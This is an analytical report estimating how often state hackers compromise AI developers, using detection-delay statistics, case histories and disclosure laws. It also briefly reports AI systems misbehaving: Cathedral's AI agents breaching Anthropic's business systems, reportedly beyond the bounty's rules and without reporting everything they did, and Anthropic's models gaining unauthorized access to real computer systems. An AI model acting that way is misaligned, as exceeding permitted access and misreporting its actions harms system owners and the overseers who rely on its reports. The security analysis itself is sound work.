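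This makes the result depend on what counts as a step. The model adds one step for the Covid period, one for being a retailer and one for being an online shop, and treats all three as equal. There is no particular reason why home working should raise the risk of attack as much as running a shop does. Adding company size lowers the estimate for the canton of Zug by three quarters, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates don't overlap.

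The factors also fail the study's own tests. Bellert and colleagues checked whether factors meant to affect only one of the two chances also affected the other. A test statistic above about 6.6 would count against the assumption that they don't, and theirs ranged from 31 to 145, so they advise caution. Company size may affect both chances, because large companies attract more attacks but also employ people who notice and report them. Companies from other cantons account for 74% of the St Gallen incidents, but they enter the data only if they have reported something there. Being from another canton therefore predicts reporting because of how the researchers assembled the data.

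The method did work on a million simulated observations, estimating an attack rate of 72.7% when the true rate was 72.1%. But the simulated attacks followed the curve that the method assumes, and about 60% of the observations had a recorded attack, compared with 0.03% in St Gallen. The simulation is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are doubtful.

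These estimates shouldn't be used as multipliers for espionage. The company records consist mostly of fraud, and in Swiss police statistics for 2023, obtaining data without authorization made up only 4% of digital offences. A version for espionage would need a factor that changes how often spies attack without changing how often victims find out. Such a factor is hard to find, because a government that sees spies taking an interest in an industry may warn the companies in it. A new disclosure law is a better candidate for a factor that changes reporting, much like the differences between state laws that Bisogni and colleagues used. But only three espionage filings are known under the SEC rule, which is too few to fit a model.

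Even thousands of filings would not reveal how many intrusions there were of a kind that never comes to light. Such intrusions add nothing to the records under any law or in any industry, so the records would look the same whether there were ten or ten thousand.

### Correcting for late reports

Some missing cases are only late, which makes the count for the most recent year too low. If 40% of the cases that ever become public do so within a year, a researcher can divide last year's count by 0.4, which is the same as multiplying it by 2.5. In general,

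**corrected count = cases known so far ÷ share of cases normally public by now**

In this invented example, a researcher looks back from the end of 2025:

| Year of intrusion | Public in first year | Public in second year | Public in third year | Known so far | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | – | 7 | 10 |
| 2025 | 6 | – | – | 6 | 15 |

The known cases fall from 10 to 6, although intrusions are increasing. Of the 23 known cases, 14 became public in their first year, but this 61% overestimates the first-year share because it includes the 2025 cases, which can't have a long delay yet. Dividing 6 by 0.61 would therefore give too low an estimate for 2025, about 10 intrusions.

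Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, avoid this error by starting with the longest delays. In the example, 3 of the 10 cases from 2023 became public only in their third year, so 70% of cases are public by the end of their second. The 7 known cases from 2024 therefore imply an estimated total of 10. Across 2023 and 2024, 6 of the 20 cases, or 30%, became public in their second year. The remaining 40% become public in their first year, so the 6 known cases from 2025 imply an estimated total of 15.

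They applied the method to American incidents in a private database at AIR Worldwide, a company that models risks for insurers. They estimated that organizations discovered between 8% and 18% of incidents almost at once, while the rest clustered around a much longer delay. The uncorrected counts fell after 2016, but the corrected ones rose.

The delays also changed over time, which is a problem for a method that predicts new delays from old ones. In the quick group, the average delay was under 60 days until early 2016 but about 140 days by early 2018. To test their corrections, Sangari and Dallal used the incidents known at the end of 2017 to predict how many would be known a year later. The predictions were close for older incidents and too low for recent ones. When the researchers repeated the test a year later, most predictions were too high. The direction of the trend is probably more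 reliable than the size of any one correction.

The correction also requires the date each intrusion began. Sangari and Dallal left out incidents that had no date. Companies often don't give one. Brau and colleagues found that only 39% of 977 disclosed breaches came with the date the company became aware of the problem. Those companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 to disclose it.

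### How long spies stay hidden

Some espionage campaigns stay hidden for far longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant found in 2025. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's investigators link to UNC5221, the Chinese group suspected of the F5 intrusion, and to related groups. The spies installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on equipment that can't run ordinary security software, such as network appliances, and stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

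Other recent discoveries took even longer. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026) reports that the security firm Sygnia found a group linked to China had been inside a large organization's isolated network since 2016. *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an unknown attacker stole 130 gigabytes of government files. Individual cases can't show how common such delays are, but a correction based on delays of a year or two would have missed both.

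Long stays also mean that many companies have an intruder at any given moment without knowing it. If spies break in at a steady rate, then

**undetected intruders at any moment = break-ins per year × average stay in years**

A group that enters 50 companies a year and stays for an average of 393 days, or 1.08 years, would be inside about 54 companies at any given time (50 × 1.08), even if every victim eventually found out.

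More BRICKSTORM cases are likely to surface. When Google published its findings in September 2025, it also released a tool for detecting the backdoor. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant Consulting's chief technology officer, expected many organizations to discover current or past compromises, according to CyberScoop. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that companies might keep finding traces for at least two more years. A count of the campaign's victims made in December 2026 is therefore probably too low, even if every company that has found the backdoor has disclosed it.

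The 393-day average leaves out intrusions that nobody found, and the surviving evidence can also make an intruder's stay look shorter than it was. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, according to Mandiant, so the records of the original break-in are often gone by the time they discover the backdoor. The oldest trace investigators can find may date from months after the spies arrived.

### Cases that never surface

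A delay correction estimates how many cases will eventually become public. Sangari and Dallal describe their own result as the number of incidents that people will eventually report. To get from there to all compromises, a researcher needs another share:

**total = cases known so far ÷ (share of eventual reports that have arrived × share of cases that ever become public)**

In the earlier example, correcting for delay raised the 6 known cases from 2025 to 15. If only a quarter of compromises ever become public, the total is 15 ÷ 0.25, or 60.

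Reporting delays contain no information about what share of intrusions eventually become public. Spies might compromise 60 companies in one country, where 15 cases eventually become public, and 15 companies in another, where all of them do. If the reports arrive on the same dates, a researcher has identical data from both countries and will estimate 15 intrusions for each. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the other 45 cases in the first country are never reported.

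Intrusions can go undetected because the evidence doesn't last. Yoder and colleagues report that in several cases the BRICKSTORM backdoor was no longer on the compromised systems, and investigators found it only by examining old backups. A victim without such backups might have found nothing.

Suppose that a spy stays for 12 months and then leaves, that the logs survive for another 3 months, and that the victim has a 5% chance of discovering the intrusion in each of those 15 months. The chance that the victim ever finds out is

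1 − 0.95^15 = 54%

Every discovery happens within 15 months, so a researcher who waits two years will see that new cases have stopped and conclude that the count is complete, although 46% of the compromises are missing.

Statisticians can extend the curve to allow for delays longer than any they have seen, as Sangari and Dallal do, but they must judge where it should end. Sangari and Dallal's calculation gives less weight to curves with many delays of more than ten years, about as long as the spies in the Sygnia case had already gone unnoticed. A longer limit would raise the estimate without any new evidence, and the calculation would still assume that every case eventually comes to light.

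To estimate the share of intrusions that victims never detect, researchers have to search systems whether or not their owners suspect an intrusion. Yoder and colleagues say that several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. If a random sample of 200 companies scanned theirs and 8 found traces of it, including 2 that already knew about the intrusion, the detection rate for that campaign would be about 25%. The sample would have to be random because companies that volunteer for such a scan probably watch their networks more closely than most. The scan would miss spies who used other tools and victims whose backups don't go back far enough.

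## What AI developers have disclosed and what they must report

A foreign state might want several kinds of secret from a developer of advanced AI models. The most compact are the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training code and unpublished research methods are also valuable. Like NXP's chip designs, these secrets seldom fall under breach-notification laws.

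### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed confidential work. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. Executives told the whole staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board.

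The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI on 4 July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous sources (Hollingworth, 2024, *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*). The whole company had known about it for about 15 months by then.

OpenAI's executives decided not to announce the breach because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Fortune (2024) reports that the company did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement. Its view that no state was involved therefore seems to rest on its own judgement, without help from the agencies most likely to recognize a foreign spy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, responded to the breach with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing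 its secrets.

The OpenAI breach is the clearest known case of a breach exposing an AI developer's technical secrets, and the company probably had no legal duty to disclose it.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, news came out that Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, had got into some of Anthropic's business systems while testing Anthropic under a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Its AI agents found a way in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

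The Washington Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's account. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Post's reporting on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the agents reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the code of its AI systems or any model weights.

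Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would notice a spy, because Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software and, unlike a spy, had no need to stay hidden for months.

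In its draft, Cathedral called the test a warning that flaws in ordinary office software could endanger the most advanced organizations. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not reported everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. The Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

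Cathedral's entry counts as an intrusion only if it went beyond what the bounty allowed, which is part of the dispute. No foreign state is suspected. Anthropic told federal officials about the entry, but the case became public because Cathedral wrote a report. According to people familiar with the matter, Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security at leading AI developers, whereas a foreign intelligence service would want to avoid drawing attention to it.

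### Suppliers and parent companies

OpenAI has disclosed at least two incidents that began with third-party software. In November 2025 an attacker took data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI announced the theft the day after Mixpanel gave it the affected data, and said the attacker had not entered OpenAI's own systems.

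In the other incident, attackers put malicious code into Axios, a widely used programming library, on 31 March 2026. An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the code. OpenAI disclosed this in April and said it had found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or altered its software. Google's investigators linked the attack on the library to a North Korean group known mainly for stealing money, so a state connection is plausible, but espionage is not the obvious motive.

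In June 2025, criminals stole business contact details from one of Google's customer databases, hosted by the software company Salesforce. Google disclosed the theft that August by updating a blog post about the same criminals.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Public | Made public by | What the intruder reached | State suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Two insiders, through the press | Technical discussions | No, in OpenAI's view |
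| Google's Salesforce database | June 2025 | Unclear | August 2025 | Google | Business contacts | No |
| Mixpanel, OpenAI's supplier | November 2025 | 9 November | 26 November 2025 | OpenAI and Mixpanel | Developers' contact details | No |
| Axios library at OpenAI | 31 March 2026 | Unclear | April 2026 | OpenAI | A process for signing applications | North Korea |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | By October 2026 | Same day, according to Anthropic | October 2026 | Cathedral's report, through the press | Business systems, including staff messages | No |

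The table is probably incomplete because suppliers suffer so many breaches. It also leaves out two cases of state espionage at companies that now build advanced AI, Operation Aurora at Google in 2009–10 and Midnight Blizzard's theft of email from Microsoft. Neither is known to have targeted AI models. They would belong in the table if the aim were to count all intrusions at these companies rather than only those that reached their AI work.

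The forum breach took the longest to become public. The hacker took technical information but no customer data, and OpenAI had no outside supplier that might announce the breach first. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is what we would expect from the earlier evidence on espionage.

### Incidents that are not compromises

A count of compromises should exclude failed attacks, such as a suspected state group's attempt to get into OpenAI. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had sent its employees emails with malicious attachments. OpenAI said the emails to corporate accounts had been blocked.

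Employees can also steal secrets they already have permission to see. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Cases like these tend to become public through the courts, so they may be disclosed at a very different rate from hacking.

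Weights have leaked in a similar way. Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model in early 2023, and somebody soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Both leaks became known because anyone could download the weights, which a spy would keep private.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation can cause serious commercial loss, but the copier uses the service from outside and never obtains the model's weights.

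In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet, with chat histories and secret keys inside. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Anybody could have copied the data before then, but without evidence that somebody did, the case is an exposure and not a known compromise.

### Anthropic's listing and the SEC rule

The SEC's Item 1.05 requires listed companies to report material incidents. Until recently it covered only AI developers in large listed groups such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but xAI and Anthropic came under it in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as xAI's owner, and SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34%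 above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI and Mistral are still private, so the rule does not cover them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported the Cathedral case the same day. Press coverage of the filing's risk factors focused on other dangers. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlighted the possibility of models developing too quickly for adequate safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed to a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

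A registration statement is a poor guide to past intrusions. The form doesn't require a list of them. A company must disclose the ones that are material to investors, and buyers can sue if it omits a material fact, but it can leave out any it considers immaterial and can't report any it hasn't found. The SolarWinds settlements suggest that companies aren't allowed to describe a known attack as merely hypothetical. Anthropic will have to state in its first annual report, due in 2027, whether earlier incidents have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

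Anthropic is large enough that it could judge a costly intrusion immaterial. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering, according to CBS News, so a theft with an expected cost of $500 million would equal about 0.6% of that amount. Anthropic would find it hard to call the theft of a leading model's weights immaterial, because its value depends on its models, but it could much more easily dismiss the theft of a few research ideas.

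### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass a law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The governor signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

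In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their removal, counts as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This condition excludes most espionage, because a spy who copies the weights probably injures nobody. Even if the stolen model later helped to cause deaths, the developer might not learn of the connection for years.

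Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law counts intangible property, and stolen weights could be worth that much. But the loss must come from an incident in which a frontier model did certain things, such as carry out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A spying operation directed by people would not qualify, although one run almost entirely by an AI agent might, under an untested reading of the law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

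The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power does not have to report the theft of its weights, even if the theft leads to harm.

The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, but the state can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary that leaves out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

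SB 53 may create some indirect pressure to disclose. Large developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. A company that knew spies had taken its weights would have to word its public statements carefully. But the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can follow every procedure it has published and still have its weights stolen.

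### New York's law and the EU code

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including the condition that the incident result in death or bodily injury. The act kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

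The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of the three that plainly covers stolen weights. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the code lists the removal of weights as an example. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

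| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is theft of weights enough by itself? | No, somebody must die or suffer injury | No, after the amendments | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
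| Does the public see it? | No, only an anonymized annual summary | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act, but the act defines these by the harm they cause, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A non-signatory could therefore argue that copying weights is not yet a serious incident. The duty also probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally and never offers in Europe, though spies may want such a model most.

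### Voluntary commitments in late 2026

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might learn of a compromise that the company had kept quiet, or notice that nobody had looked for one, but neither the safety teams nor the audits would make this public.

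The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to incident reporting. The six countries and ten companies that signed it on 9 November promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines and that Google and Meta had not signed. Shared alerts could help other developers check whether the same spies had entered their systems, as Fox-IT's investigation of an airline helped uncover the hackers at NXP. If the alerts name the companies affected, governments could also compare those victims with their own records.

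### What could still lawfully stay secret

If a hacker broke into OpenAI's forum again in December 2026 and took the same kind of material, the company would probably still have no duty to tell the public, because it is not listed and research discussions are neither personal data nor weights. The EU code might require a confidential report if OpenAI considered the breach serious and related to a model it offers in Europe. Anthropic would now have to consider whether the same theft was material, and could lawfully stay silent if it reasonably decided that investors would not care.

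If a spy copied OpenAI's weights without hurting anyone, OpenAI would have to report the theft to the European Commission within five days of discovering it, provided the code covered the model. It would not have to tell Californian officials, its customers or the public. A listed company would probably have to file a Form 8-K, although the Attorney General could delay the filing on national security grounds. DeepSeek or another private Chinese developer would not have to disclose a theft to American investors.

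If the intruder also accessed personal data, breach-notification laws could require a notice, but the notice might describe only the customer records and leave out any stolen technical files.

The first Californian summary, due in 2027, could therefore list no stolen weights even if spies had copied several companies' models the year before.

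## A worked estimate for AI developers

The public record contains very few state intrusions at AI developers. It can still help estimate how often they happen, but the estimate depends more on assumptions about how many intrusions stay hidden than on the record itself.

This estimate counts the firm-years in which a state's hackers compromised the company at least once. It covers six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) over the five years from 2022 to 2026. That makes 30 firm-years, or strictly 29, because xAI was founded in 2023.

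### How many disclosed cases there are

Microsoft is the only one of the six with a clear public case of state espionage in this period. Midnight Blizzard got into its employees' email in November 2023, a few months after Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key. Nobody has established when Storm-0558 obtained the key, but if that case belongs to 2023, both intrusions fall in the same firm-year and count once. Counting every year in which an intruder was present would add 2024, because Midnight Blizzard still had access that January.

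The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the infiltration of Microsoft's email as a breach at a leading AI company. It also says that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. An analyst who counts only intrusions that reached AI models or research would therefore start from zero cases.

Broader rules give higher counts. Including the malicious code that ran in OpenAI's signing process in March 2026, which investigators linked to North Korea, would raise the count to two, although the code may not have given the attackers working access. The count would rise to three if the intruder in OpenAI's forum in 2023 worked for a state, contrary to what the company believed. Thefts by employees are not intrusions, so the count excludes Linwei Ding, who took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure, according to Splice Today's *America's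 AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. Including insiders would add Google in 2022 and 2023.

One case is a reasonable starting point, but it is a choice.

### One case and two unknowns

The expected number of disclosed cases is a product:

**disclosed cases = firm-years × compromise rate × visibility rate**

With one case in 30 firm-years, the compromise rate times the visibility rate is 1/30, or about 3.3%. To get the compromise rate alone, the analyst has to divide by a visibility rate from another source. If half of all compromised firm-years become public, the compromise rate is about 7% a year. If a tenth do, it is 33%, and if one in 30 does, it is 100%.

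More disclosures would not remove the need for that outside number. Suppose states compromise 6.7% of firm-years in one world, and half of those compromises become public. In another world, states compromise 67% of firm-years, but only 5% of the compromises become public. Both worlds have a disclosed compromise in about 1 in 30 firm-years. Over 30 firm-years, both therefore have a 36% chance of no disclosed cases, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. The chances would also match over any other number of firm-years.

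A visibility rate of 2% gives a compromise rate of 167%, which is impossible, but the true visibility rate could still be that low. If states compromised all six companies every year and each firm-year of compromise had a 2% chance of becoming public, the expected number of disclosed cases would be 0.6. There would be a 45% chance of seeing at least one, so the single disclosed case could be due to chance.

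The visibility rate in this formula applies to firm-years, so it can be higher than the rate for single compromises. If spies compromise a company three times in a year, and each compromise has a 5% chance of becoming public, the firm-year has a 14% chance of appearing in the record.

### How much one case could be luck

A single case is compatible with a wide range of products. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. At the lower end there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more cases, and at the upper end only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none:

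**lower limit: 1 − (1 − q)^30 = 2.5%, so q = 0.08%**

**upper limit: (1 − q)^30 + 30q(1 − q)^29 = 2.5%, so q = 17.2%**

Here q is the compromise rate multiplied by the visibility rate. At a visibility rate of 50%, the compromise rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34% a year, and at 10%, anywhere from 0.8% to 100%. If visibility is below about 17%, one disclosed case is consistent with states compromising every one of these companies every year.

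Even this interval is too narrow. It treats the 30 firm-years as independent, but one spy group may use the same method against several developers, and one intrusion can span two years. It also assumes the six companies have the same rates. But Microsoft has been a listed company throughout, and it runs email for governments that needed to know about the breaches. Excluding Microsoft leaves 25 firm-years with no disclosed state espionage.

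### If the count is zero

Finding no visible cases in 30 firm-years puts an upper limit on q, the compromise rate multiplied by the visibility rate. The one-sided 95% limit solves (1 − q)^30 = 5%, which gives q = 9.5%. If the visibility rate is 50%, the compromise rate could be as high as 19%. If it is 10%, the compromise rate could be as high as 95%, and if it is below 9.5%, the limit doesn't rule out any compromise rate.

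If visibility is 10%, it would take about 300 firm-years without a disclosed compromise to show that the compromise rate is below 10%. For six companies, that is 50 years.

Seeing no cases is still some evidence that the compromise rate is low, but the strength of that evidence depends on visibility. Suppose the compromise rate is either 5% or 50%, and both seem equally likely at first. If visibility is 10%, the chance of seeing no cases is 86% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. Seeing none is therefore four times as likely at the lower rate, which raises the probability of that rate from 50% to 80%. If visibility is 2%, seeing none is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is hardly reassuring and raises the probability to just 57%.

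According to Edouard Harris, a security official at an AI lab wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no models resembling the lab's work had appeared in China (The Washington Times, 2024). Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which had studied AI security for the US State Department. The absence of such models is some evidence that nobody had released a copied model. But a state could use stolen weights privately, and a developer could apply stolen research methods to a model that looks like its own work.

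### Detection and disclosure separately

The two parts of the visibility rate, detection and disclosure, rest on different evidence.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-years | – | 30 | – | Choice of firms and years |
| Disclosed cases | 0 | 1 | 3 | Evidence, but it depends on the counting rule |
| Detection rate | 5% | 25% | 50% | Low value from Storm-0558; the others are assumptions |
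| Disclosure rate | 5% | 24% | 50% | Low value from Salt Typhoon, middle from SolarWinds; high value is an assumption |

The 5% detection rate is based on Storm-0558, in which one of 22 victims noticed the spies on its own, so it suits an intrusion where no outsider holds the evidence.

No study measures how often AI developers detect spies, and the nearest evidence concerns other kinds of incident. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 led the company to contractors at data-labelling vendors who had been misusing an Anthropic access key for several weeks. One detection and one miss are compatible with a detection rate of 50%, but neither the contractors nor Cathedral's agents had a spy's reasons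 to stay hidden.

Of the two campaigns behind the disclosure rates, SolarWinds matches AI developers better because many of its victims were technology companies. The 50% figure accounts for the unusual amount of press coverage AI developers get.

Each cell shows the visibility rate and then the compromise rate that one case in 30 firm-years would imply:

| | Disclosure 5% | Disclosure 24% | Disclosure 50% |
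|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection 5%** | 0.25%: over 100% | 1.2%: over 100% | 2.5%: over 100% |
| **Detection 25%** | 1.25%: over 100% | 6%: 56% | 12.5%: 27% |
| **Detection 50%** | 2.5%: over 100% | 12%: 28% | 25%: 13% |

Five of the nine combinations give impossible rates. The top left one is hard to reconcile with the record, because even if states compromised every company every year, the chance of seeing a case would be only 7%. The other four could plausibly explain a single case if the compromise rate is high.

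An analyst can avoid impossible answers by starting with a distribution that stops at 100%. If every compromise rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, the analyst's median is 50%, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 5% to 95%. The analyst then finds one publicly disclosed case in 30 firm-years, which is five years of records from six companies. If visibility is 6%, the middle value, the median rises to 56% and the range becomes 14% to 95%. The record makes very low rates less likely but otherwise changes the estimate little.

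### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their middle values gives the following:

| What changes | Range | Compromise rate | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in how many cases surfaced | 95% interval for the product | 1.4% to over 100% | About 200 |
| Detection rate | 5% to 50% | Over 100% to 28% | 10 |
| Disclosure rate | 5% to 50% | Over 100% to 27% | 10 |
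| Counting rule | 1 to 3 cases | 56% to over 100% | 3 |

The ratios ignore the ceiling at 100%. Chance adds the most uncertainty because there is only one disclosed case. With 100 disclosed cases in 3,000 firm-years, the 95% interval for the product would shrink to between 2.7% and 4.1%, a ratio of 1.5. The combined uncertainty in detection and disclosure would still span a ratio of 100, because more disclosed cases would not narrow the range for either.

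Detection is the weaker of those two inputs, even though both ranges are equally wide, because measuring it means searching companies that suspect nothing.

### Whether AI developers are easier or harder to see

AI developers can afford good security teams, which should raise the detection rate, but they may also face more capable spies than most companies do. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with states that use new chains of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The company said that no leading developer could meet the standard of protecting against such attackers. A company can sometimes detect an attacker it can't stop, but it will often struggle to do so.

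*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by Gladstone AI, contains older evidence of weak monitoring. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that a flaw would have let any employee copy model weights off the company's servers undetected, and that it went unaddressed for months. This is one person's account, and several researchers told them that security at the leading labs had since improved somewhat.

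Many espionage victims learn of an intrusion from a government, and AI developers may get less of this help than they need. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that the labs were not receiving regular threat intelligence. In December 2026, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, was still arguing that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

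After Anthropic found that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, it said there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This was a failure of its own safeguards, not an intrusion, but it went unnoticed through the company's first risk report.

Once a developer knows about a compromise, the public is probably more likely to hear of it than it would be with most companies, because reporters follow the industry closely and its staff talk. Harris and Harris say that they were receiving updates on confidential training runs as early as 2020, even though they were outsiders, and that leaks remain extremely common. OpenAI's forum breach also came out through insiders, but only 15 months after executives had told the whole staff. A compromise known only to ten people in a security team could stay secret much longer. One former researcher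 told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

Some developers also volunteer bad news. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which the company had reported in July, where its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the August report with revealing alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and presumes that it did not silently leave out the worst. We can't test that presumption by counting disclosures. The July incidents also had outside victims who might have exposed them.

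Investors value all the leading AI developers largely for what they know how to build, so the developers have a strong motive not to disclose espionage. OpenAI, at least, has few legal duties that would require it to disclose anyway.

AI developers seem less likely than other victims to detect a spy, but more likely to be named once they do. A visibility rate between about 2% and 12% fits these arguments best. At 12%, one disclosed case implies a compromise rate of 28%, while at 2% the record sets no useful upper limit. Someone who thinks a developer's security team catches most state hackers could reasonably choose 25% or more, which lowers the estimated compromise rate to 13% or less.

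### What experts believe

Dividing 1/30 by an independent estimate of the compromise rate would give the visibility rate. Experts have made strong statements about past compromises, but none seems to have published a percentage.

The strongest claim comes from Harris and Harris, who wrote that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab employees, intelligence professionals and former operators of state hacking campaigns. A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence gave them the same assessment. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights.

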